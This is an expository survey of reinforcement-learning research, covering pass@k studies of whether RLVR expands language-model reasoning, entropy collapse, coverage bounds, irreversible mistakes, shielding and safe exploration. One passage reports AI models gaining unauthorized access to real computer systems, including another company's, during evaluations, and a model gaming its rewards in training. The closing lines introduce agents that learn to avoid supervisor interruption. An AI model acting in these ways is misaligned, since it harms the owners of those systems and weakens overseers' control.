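Does this training teach a model to solve new problems, or does it make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally? Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. For a question with success chance *p*, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, they draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* samples includes at least one of them:

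$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average the result over all questions in a test.

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of success on every question. Training raises this to 90% on four fifths of the questions and lowers it to zero on the rest, so pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%. But with 32 samples per question, the base model solves about 81% of them and the trained model solves 80%. With 128 samples, the base model solves almost all of them.

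Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared base models to versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested other models on programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

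Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves. Over 450 updates, its pass@1 on held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. A trained model of the same size solved 19 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

A model can guess the right number in a mathematics problem without a valid argument, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, there were 25 that it had solved only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

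They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR methods can achieve, but their figures include some exceptions. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the MATH500 benchmark at *k* = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three also scored higher on the harder competition problems, by at most 0.6 points. These differences are small, but they make it hard to claim that the training always narrows what a model can solve.

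### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Whether a solution is new is partly a matter of degree. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model normally gives every possible answer a positive probability, so training can only raise the probability of answers that were already possible, even if that probability was once too small to matter. Sampling can also miss solutions by chance. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 8,192 chance of success, there is a 37% chance that all of 8,192 attempts will fail.

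The main contrary evidence in 2025 came from ProRL, which trains a model for much longer and tries to keep it exploring. It penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaces that copy. According to Wu and colleagues and *AuXSpec* (2026), ProRL's developers reported that prolonged training can substantially extend the range of problems a model can solve, especially in areas where the starting model is weak.

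Wu and colleagues tested the released ProRL models, which have 1.5 billion parameters, with up to 16,384 samples per question on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, one ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL's advantage remained at the largest number of samples tested. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. ProRL therefore extends what the model can solve in some areas but reduces it overall.

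Some results from 2026 favour expansion more clearly. *AuXSpec* uses reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs, after a first stage of imitating examples. Out of 300 problems, with *k* = 256 samples each, reinforcement learning gained 33 that the model had not solved before and lost only one. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at *k* = 128 to 10.6 at *k* = 256, so the starting model might also solve some of these 33 problems at larger *k*. *KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent, reports that the agent's best result in two attempts beats the base model's best in 16. This is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because the base models in their study often needed many more than 16 samples to overtake the trained models.

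*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time. The paper also found that short training mostly changes how a model formats its answers. But when the researchers restarted training after an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

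Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems as training continued. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

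Solutions can also be new combinations of familiar steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers, using solution structures absent from training. *Composition-RL* (2026) combines pairs of problems into two-step problems for training. On unseen three-step problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original problems.

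Such recombination depends on what the model is trained on. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from the reinforcement learning stage and found that training on the remaining skills did not restore the missing ones.

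A teacher can supply solutions that the model doesn't find itself. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they showed the model worked solutions to about 20 of these problems. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training can raise a model's limit, but not that it can do so using only the model's own attempts.

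### How training narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, even if the checker rewards every correct answer equally. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 20%, solves it by method B with probability 2%, and otherwise fails. The exact policy gradient raises each method's parameter in proportion to the method's current probability, so at first A's parameter rises ten times as fast as B's. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, A has a probability of about 98.4%, and B has fallen to about 0.6% because A's parameter rose faster.

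Researchers often track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. For a choice between two tokens, this is equivalent to the probability of the less likely token falling from about 4.7% to 1.3%. Some decline is desirable, since a model that has learned the right answer should be more certain. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore diagnoses a collapse only if entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising.

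In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured the loss of variety directly, using Countdown puzzles because a computer can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and counted how many of these solutions it found in 320 samples per puzzle.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
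| After 50 updates | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| After 275 updates | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model first gained many solutions and then lost most of them, but it still solved more puzzles than the base model at *k* = 256. Part of the early gain came from learning the required format, which fewer than 3% of the base model's answers followed.

Most of the narrowing happened before the first arithmetic operation. After training, the model could still carry out solutions from a given family, defined by the first number and operation, but it rarely started them. It completed such solutions only 1.8% of the time on its own, and 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation.

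*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) warns that the obvious remedies, a bonus for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the base model, can make training unstable or limit how much reward the model gains. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an entropy term with a fixed weight isn't enough to prevent collapse. When Yue and colleagues added a small drift penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 answers raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

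Sampling more randomly from the trained model, until its entropy matched the base model's, helped slightly but didn't close the gap at large *k*. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't explain the loss.

Some remedies instead use an earlier version of the model. *Long-MDR* returns to the last saved version before a collapse and resumes training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Zhou and Li blended some of the final model's weights with those from update 50. The share of valid Countdown solutions that the model found rose by 37% in relative terms, with no loss in pass@1.

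Chen and colleagues propose changing which problems the model trains on. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 1. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the most common solutions. In one run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks hardly changed (37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

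Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no success in the group and ignores those with many. This wouldn't work with GRPO's formula, which gives no update when every answer fails. The researchers instead score wrong answers −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the update makes the sampled mistakes less likely and shifts probability to other answers. On MinervaMath, they compared this with a standard method that gives correct answers a reduced weight, and with two simpler remedies applied to that method:

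| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Standard method, 20 passes | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopping after 5 passes | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping problems with at least 6 of 8 answers right | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 81.1% |

All three remedies recover some or all of the loss at *k* = 256, but they lower pass@1 somewhat. A developer who needs one reliable answer may therefore prefer the standard method, while one who can generate and check hundreds of answers has more reason to preserve variety. Chen and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, and the other large-*k* comparisons described here stop at 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

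### The base model's coverage and the cost of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse the role of the base model mathematically. They separate two costs, the number of answers that someone or something has to score and the number that the model has to generate. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

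for questions *x* and answers *y*. This is a form of the concentrability coefficient in which the base model takes the place of the dataset. The target policy $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus β times a measure of its drift from the base model. If it gives an answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 100,000 samples, the coefficient is at least 50,000.

If a method learns only from its current model's ordinary samples, the number of answers it has to score may grow with this coefficient. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that avoids this by adding a bonus for exploration. Apart from logarithmic factors, XPO needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored answers, where *d* is the number of features describing an answer and ε is the acceptable shortfall. Poor coverage therefore need not increase the number of scored answers required, but nobody knows whether XPO's calculations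 can be done efficiently.

Generating the answers is harder to avoid. For rewards that differ by at most 1 and a large enough number of features, Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must generate at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

answers, unless it scores a substantial fraction of all possible answers. The second term matters when the penalty β is large, because the target policy then has to stay close to the base model. In their worst case, a single good answer is hidden among many others. The learner can sample from the base model until the answer appears, or search blindly through the model's possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially long in the number of features.

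Good coverage is also sufficient for efficient learning in this setting, as their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows. The algorithm generates many pairs of answers from the base model but requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. It then estimates the reward and uses the estimate to select among further samples from the base model. The number of scored answers stays bounded no matter how many the model generates, and the total number generated grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$ if the other quantities are fixed.

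These theorems apply to models whose internal features stay fixed while training adjusts only how those features affect the answer's probability. Fine-tuning a large network usually changes the features as well, so the lower bound doesn't cover every training method in use. It does show that clever exploration cannot, in general, eliminate the disadvantage of starting from a base model that almost never produces a good answer.

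Exploring token by token can reduce the computation required. Suppose a good answer has 20 tokens, and at each step the target policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token. The ratio for the whole answer is 2²⁰, or about a million, but the ratio for each token is only 2. Foster and colleagues prove that, if a token-by-token model of the kind they study can represent the target policy, the computation required can depend on the ratio per token instead of the ratio for the whole answer. The learner must be able to return to a partial answer and try other continuations, which is easy with text because the model can resume from any saved partial answer.

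## Why permanent mistakes rule out a general guarantee

A language model that goes wrong halfway through an answer can return to a saved partial answer and continue differently, but the delivery robot can't return from the bottom of a shaft. A simple example with a choice between two doors proves that if an environment may contain permanent mistakes like this, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in it without further assumptions.

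### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two doors that look the same. Behind one is a room where it earns a reward of 1 per step, and behind the other is a room where it earns nothing. Neither room has an exit. Marcus Hutter used this example in his 2000 paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

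Heaven is behind the left door in one world and behind the right door in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses the left door. The agent has no data before its first choice, so *p* is the same in both worlds. Over *T* steps, its expected losses are

$$(1-p)\,T \quad \text{in the first world and} \quad p\,T \quad \text{in the second.}$$

The agent's expected losses in the two worlds add up to *T*, so it loses at least half of the possible reward in one of them. Tossing a fair coin loses exactly half in both, and any other rule loses more than half in one. The agent can't explore first to reduce this loss, because it can only learn which world it is in by making a choice it can't reverse.

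A safe alternative reduces the loss without eliminating it. Suppose the robot can always ride the lift for a reward of 0.5 per step. The stairs lead permanently to a reward of 1 per step in one building and 0 in the other. If the robot rides the lift for τ steps and then climbs, it loses 0.5τ in the good building, compared with climbing at once. In the bad building it loses 0.5(*T* − τ), compared with never climbing. The two losses add up to *T*/2 for every τ, including τ = *T*, where the robot never climbs. Until the robot climbs, both buildings produce the same data, so it can't time its climb differently in each. Its expected loss is therefore at least *T*/4 in one of them.

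Hutter also describes a hard task in which mistakes aren't permanent. Only one of *N* possible outputs earns a reward, as with a password. Whatever order the agent tries them in, there is an environment where its first *N* − 1 attempts fail. With a million possible outputs the delay is long, but the agent can then earn the full reward forever. Its average loss per step therefore goes to zero, whereas an agent that picks the wrong door keeps losing 1 per step.

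### Assuming that the agent can go back

*REGAL* (2012), by Bartlett and Tewari, states that regret guarantees are impossible for MDPs in general, because the agent might be in a state from which it can't reach the best states. Most of the theory therefore assumes a communicating MDP. *REGAL* allows a slightly broader class, "weakly communicating" MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. For example, a robot might start on a loading dock and eventually go through a one-way door into the building. It can't return to the dock, but leaving wasn't a mistake, because no policy could have kept it there.

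Under such assumptions, the theory has become very precise. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret grows as log *T* times a constant that depends on the MDP, and shows that no reasonable algorithm can achieve a smaller constant in every communicating MDP. The paper leaves open what happens without the communicating assumption.

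Regular resets are the other common assumption. Suppose someone returns the agent to the two doors every 100 steps. If it picks the wrong door in the first episode, it loses 100, and from then on it picks the other door. Its total loss is at most 100, however long it runs.

Some work on "non-communicating" MDPs still excludes traps. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* deals with states the agent can never enter, such as impossible combinations of position and speed in mountain car. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 may keep looking for a way into them, and its regret then grows linearly. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, stops considering a transition to an unseen state once it has tried the state-action pair more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step *t*. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 50 tries at step one million. The threshold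 rises over time, so TUCRL can reconsider a transition it had dismissed. The proof assumes the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out the shaft.

What happens if a robot uses an algorithm designed for communicating MDPs in a building with a trap? It is well known, according to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that such agents fall in. The regret guarantee itself implies this. Suppose the lift earns 0.5 per step in two buildings. In the first, the stairs lead to work that earns 1 per step, and the robot can come back down whenever it likes. In the second, they lead to a shaft. In the first building, a robot that hasn't climbed loses about 0.5 on each step, so

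$$0.5\,T \times \Pr(\text{no climb in } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \text{expected regret}(T)$$

If the algorithm guarantees an expected regret of at most $10\sqrt{T}$ in communicating MDPs, its expected regret after a million steps is at most 10,000. The probability that the robot still hasn't climbed is then at most 2%. Both buildings produce the same data until the first climb, so in the second building the robot also climbs, and ends up in the shaft, with a probability of at least 98%. A better regret guarantee for the first building makes the fall in the second even more likely.

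*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) drops the assumption. Multichain MDPs are the general case, in which an agent may settle permanently in one of several regions, some better than others. Yu and Heidt consider essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions to be an example, such as a robot that drives down a slope too steep to climb again. Their algorithm receives the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action but not the probabilities or rewards. It uses the graph to find the regions within which the agent can move freely, then learns the best average reward in each region and decides whether the agent should stay there or leave by a particular exit.

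Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm finds an optimal policy with probability 1 if it gets enough data from all the relevant regions. They note that this may take several separate runs, because a single agent may never reach some of them. In the two-door problem, the graph would show that neither room has an exit, but not which one gives reward. To find out, someone would have to send a separate agent through each door, and the agent in the worse room would be stuck there.

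### An agent that tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than sublinear regret because it doesn't count the agent's past losses. Even so, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that in general an agent can't meet this standard and also avoid permanent mistakes.

In their setting, an environment is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. It may change over time, its situations need not recur exactly, and nobody resets it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the highest possible value is also 1. The main theorem has two premises:

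- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best available value goes to zero with probability 1.
- The true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. One such event is the destruction of the agent.

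An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation from which it could cause the event. More exactly, there must be a fixed behaviour that, when followed for *k* steps from that situation, causes the event with probability greater than ε, where *k* and ε never change. If the robot passes an open shaft every day, and driving straight ahead for three steps would wreck it with probability above 0.001, its destruction is accessible.

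The proof depends on Cohen, Catt and Hutter's "Try Everything" lemma, which states that the agent carries out every computable behaviour, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The lemma would be false if, for example, the robot leaned over a railing exactly 1,000 times, gained nothing, and never leaned again, although it kept passing the railing forever.

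We can define a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot leans over the railing for the 1,001st time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is computable, because a program could simulate the real one and count the leans. The robot never leans again, so the two environments produce the same data with the same probabilities. But in the second environment, whenever the robot passes the railing, one more lean would have a value of 1. The robot's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because the real environment has no heaven. The robot therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the first premise.

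The argument works for any number of leans. Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend it to longer behaviours one step at a time. If the robot carries out the first four steps of a behaviour infinitely often, we can imagine an environment in which completing the fifth leads to heaven.

The theorem then follows. If destruction remains accessible, the robot carries out the dangerous behaviour infinitely often, and each attempt destroys it with probability above ε. The chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

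The proof holds even if the robot thinks heaven is unlikely. The robot has to lean again because its designers asked for success in every computable environment, including this one. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

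### How much the premises ask for

The class of all computable environments is so wide that it includes worlds where the 1,001st lean brings permanent bliss, and most designers would happily give up success in those worlds. In a finite MDP with fixed probabilities, 1,000 useless leans would be strong evidence that the next one would be useless too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter defend the wide class on the grounds that the real world isn't a finite, fully observable MDP. They worry that a result for MDPs alone would leave people hoping the problem will disappear as AI advances.

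A narrower class helps with dangers that the agent already has evidence about, but not with the first attempt. To be asymptotically optimal in both the building with the good staircase and the one with the shaft, the robot must climb at least once, and in the second building a single climb can ruin it. A Bayes-optimal agent may instead decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it then gives up asymptotic optimality. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason not to make asymptotic optimality the goal for agents in dangerous places. Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly conclude that safe exploration researchers need to work out which guarantees to aim for.

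The premise that there is no heaven still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, a robot that receives a reward of 1 on every sixth step and 0 otherwise never has a value above about 0.21. The premise also holds if the best job in the building gives a reward of 0.99 per step, because the agent can't rule out an environment that gives slightly more. It fails if good work gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a robot that knew it would receive this forever could stop exploring.

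Cohen, Catt and Hutter discuss three agents that researchers have constructed, all of which satisfy the Try Everything lemma whether or not heaven is available. One uses Thompson sampling. Another, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The third, Inq, is the strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is more likely to explore when its expected information gain is higher.

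Asymptotic optimality is also a lenient standard, since a robot that has fallen down the shaft can still meet it. This makes the theorem more striking, because an agent must risk the fall to meet even this standard. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, makes a similar point about uncertain environments with traps, where an agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores boldly enough to eventually fall into one. Lattimore and Hutter already suspected in 2011 that learning algorithms couldn't avoid this problem in environments with irreversible mistakes.

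"Incapacitated" is the least justified word in the theorem's title. Cohen, Catt and Hutter apply it to any agent whose destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they mention that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as a danger. But they grant that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself, and that destruction could become inaccessible for obscure reasons.

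Suppose the building's managers put a steel cover over the shaft and remove every other danger. The robot still delivers parcels as well as before, but its destruction is now inaccessible. An event also becomes inaccessible if the robot's chance of causing it keeps shrinking towards zero, because the chance then doesn't stay above any fixed ε. The theorem alone therefore implies that an asymptotically optimal agent won't keep avoiding a danger that remains accessible, not that every such agent comes to harm.

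The theorem also sets no deadline. An agent might try the dangerous behaviour only about seven times in its first million opportunities, as rarely as the robot with fading exploration made random choices at the foot of the stairs. If each attempt carried a risk of 0.001, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of being destroyed over that period, and it might wear out before that happened. Exploring so rarely would also make it slow to discover anything useful.

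A weaker result holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, whose shortfall needs to vanish only on average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that any event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the share of time the agent spends in situations where it could cause the event goes to zero. A robot that passes the shaft once an hour meets the danger regularly. If it passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it does so 20 times in the first million steps, and the share of steps on which it passes goes to zero. With a fixed discount factor, mistakes at these steps don't affect the long-run average, so the robot can meet the weak standard without ever exploring the shaft. It can't meet the strong standard this way, because it still passes the shaft infinitely often.

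### Recoverable errors, prior knowledge or outside help

Any positive result has to assume something that removes the two-door problem. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing theory by what it assumes:

- the agent can recover from every error,
- the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or
- the agent can get help from outside.

Communicating MDPs and resets belong to the first group. Plaut and colleagues also put asymptotic optimality there, because an agent can achieve it despite past errors. They object that none of these assumptions suits high-stakes uses, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. They also argue that training entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations after it leaves.

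Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a reset can fail even during testing. Developers use sandboxes, isolated environments that they can discard after a run, to test language models that can operate computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked real systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face in July.

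Both companies then paused some of their training. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking capabilities. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

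These incidents show the limits of a reset, although they are not evidence for the theorem about exploration because they happened in tests of trained models. In February, after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards during training, Anthropic had gone back to a copy saved three days earlier. This worked because the problem was in the model. Restoring a saved model does not undo a break-in to another organisation's computers.

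Prior knowledge can take several forms. According to Plaut and colleagues, some work assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, and other work gives it one policy known to be safe, together with regular resets. Yu and Heidt supply a transition graph. They suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but an agent that learns which transitions are irreversible by taking them could again make permanent mistakes.

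Outside help usually comes from a mentor, who can choose or demonstrate an action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose Mentee, an agent that gets help from a mentor. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that access to a mentor is also an assumption, but they consider it a natural one where people already work alongside AI systems, as when a surgeon supervises a surgical robot.

Knowledge about irreversible actions has to be very reliable, whatever its source. Suppose a hint points to the right door with probability 0.9 and the agent follows it. The expected loss is *T*/10, which still grows linearly and reaches 100,000 over a million steps. To keep it below 1,000, the hint must be wrong less than once in a thousand, and a longer lifetime requires even greater accuracy. If the agent could leave the rooms again, it could check the hint by trying both doors, and a wrong hint would cause only a short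 detour.

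## Exploring only where safety can be certified

A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can remove them before the robot starts. The robot then explores freely among the remaining actions, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning still applies. If nobody knows where the danger begins, the robot has to infer it from measurements taken at a safe distance, which requires an assumption about how quickly conditions can get worse.

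### Removing forbidden actions

Let $A'(s)$ be the actions that the designer permits in state *s*, with at least one in every state. The optimal values under this restriction satisfy

$$Q'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b \in A'(s')} Q'(s',b)$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a smaller MDP, so Q-learning converges to that MDP's best policy under the usual conditions on visits and learning rates.

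The robot can't measure how much value it loses because of the restriction. In the delivery example, a ban on the stairs leaves the robot with the lift's value of 0.59. The loss is 0.22 if the stairs are sound and zero if they are broken, but the robot's data are the same in both cases. Outside knowledge can put an upper bound on the loss. If the floor plan shows that every route takes at least two actions, no policy is worth more than 0.9, so the loss is at most 0.31.

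The maximum in the equation must leave out the forbidden actions. Suppose the table entry for climbing the stairs starts at 1. The robot is not allowed to climb them, so it never corrects this entry. An ordinary maximum would then value the foot of the stairs at 1 instead of 0.59, and the robot would go out of its way to get there.

Forbidding the final step into the shaft may also not be enough. If the robot can't stop itself sliding down a wet ramp into the shaft, the designer has to forbid stepping onto the ramp. To find all such actions, a program can start with every state-action pair whose state obeys the safety rule. It then deletes each pair that might lead to a state with no pairs left, and repeats this until it can delete no more. The robot can obey the safety rule forever by using only the surviving pairs.

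Shielding automates this calculation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues have the designer write the safety rule in a formal logic and supply a rough model of the environment. A program then computes a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield and the building together act as another MDP, so the agent can use an ordinary learning algorithm. The agent's safety depends on the rule and the model being right. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), Yang, Zheng and Li add that hand-designed limits are usually too strict, which makes the agent overly cautious.

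### Rules that depend on the agent's route

A permanent ban on an action in some state keeps the agent from learning that action's value there. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies rules that block an action depending on how the agent reached the state. In one example, a wheeled robot has a faulty motor that is more likely to fail if the robot turns right twice in a row. A supervisor can block the second right turn but allow a right turn in the same place when the robot arrives by another route.

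Such a rule "covers" the environment if, for every non-goal state and every action, some permitted sequence of actions reaches that state and then takes that action. Chen proves that every state-action pair keeps a positive probability of being tried if and only if the rule covers the environment. When it does, Q-learning can still find the optimal values of the unrestricted task.

Chen illustrates this with a four-by-four grid where the agent starts in the top left corner. One rule forbids moving right twice in a row. If the agent moves right from the start, it can't immediately move right again, but if it reaches the same square by going down, right and up, it can. This rule covers the grid. A rule that allows moving right only immediately after moving down doesn't cover it, because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right from there.

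The supervisor can enforce a rule without a model of the environment, but Chen's method for checking coverage in advance requires a known, deterministic environment. The coverage condition is also stricter than a designer may need, because a rule that forbids only worthless actions fails it but still allows the best policy.

Coverage requires that the robot be able to try every action in every state, including the step over the edge, so it cannot hold under a rule that keeps the robot out of the shaft. Chen's result therefore suits rules about wear or the order of actions better than rules about fatal actions. Even then, the table describes the unrestricted task. A robot that follows it without the supervisor may turn right twice in a row, and if the robot keeps the supervisor, the route the table rates highest may no longer be the best one allowed.

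### Learning without seeing a failure

An agent that never sees a failure can easily overrate the actions that cause one. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, try to prevent this overestimation without letting the agent visit unsafe states during training, whereas much other work only limits the cost or probability of such visits. They assume the data come from a policy $\pi_b$ that stays within a safe set. This policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough to explore the set.

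Their method replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with an average that favours actions $\pi_b$ tends to take:

$$r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_a \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is $\pi_b$ with a small probability added for every action, which keeps the formula well defined, and λ controls how strongly the formula favours actions that are likely under $\tilde\pi_b$. Suppose the lift is worth 0.59, and the untried stairs are mistakenly valued at 1 and have a probability of 0.01 under $\tilde\pi_b$. An ordinary maximum gives this state a value of 1, while the new formula with λ = 0.1 gives about 0.64.

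The learned policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. In this example, it would still take the stairs 38% of the time. Raising λ to 1 reduces this to 1.5%, but also keeps the agent closer to $\pi_b$ even where the data show that another action is better. The method makes mistaken entries less harmful, but it is safe during training only because of the assumption about $\pi_b$. The formula alone doesn't ensure safety afterwards.

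Lim and colleagues prove that the modified Bellman equation has exactly one solution. They state that existing techniques can establish convergence to it, but they omit the proof. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes, their method learned faster and more steadily than standard Q-learning from the same safe policy. This is an easy test, because falling into a hole earns nothing, so the entries left at zero for those steps were already correct.

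They also tested it on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and counted angles above 9 degrees as unsafe. The method learned stably when $\pi_b$ imitated a hand-built controller. It did less well when the agent could apply any force within a range and the researchers had to estimate $\pi_b$ from recorded safe runs. They attribute this to errors in the estimated policy. They also acknowledge that the estimated policy might choose unsafe actions, so in this setting they trained only on the recorded data.

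### When a supervisor interrupts

If a supervisor overrides a robot only some of the time, the interruptions change the data it learns from, and it may learn to avoid places where they happen. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learners still learn to act as if nobody would interrupt them.

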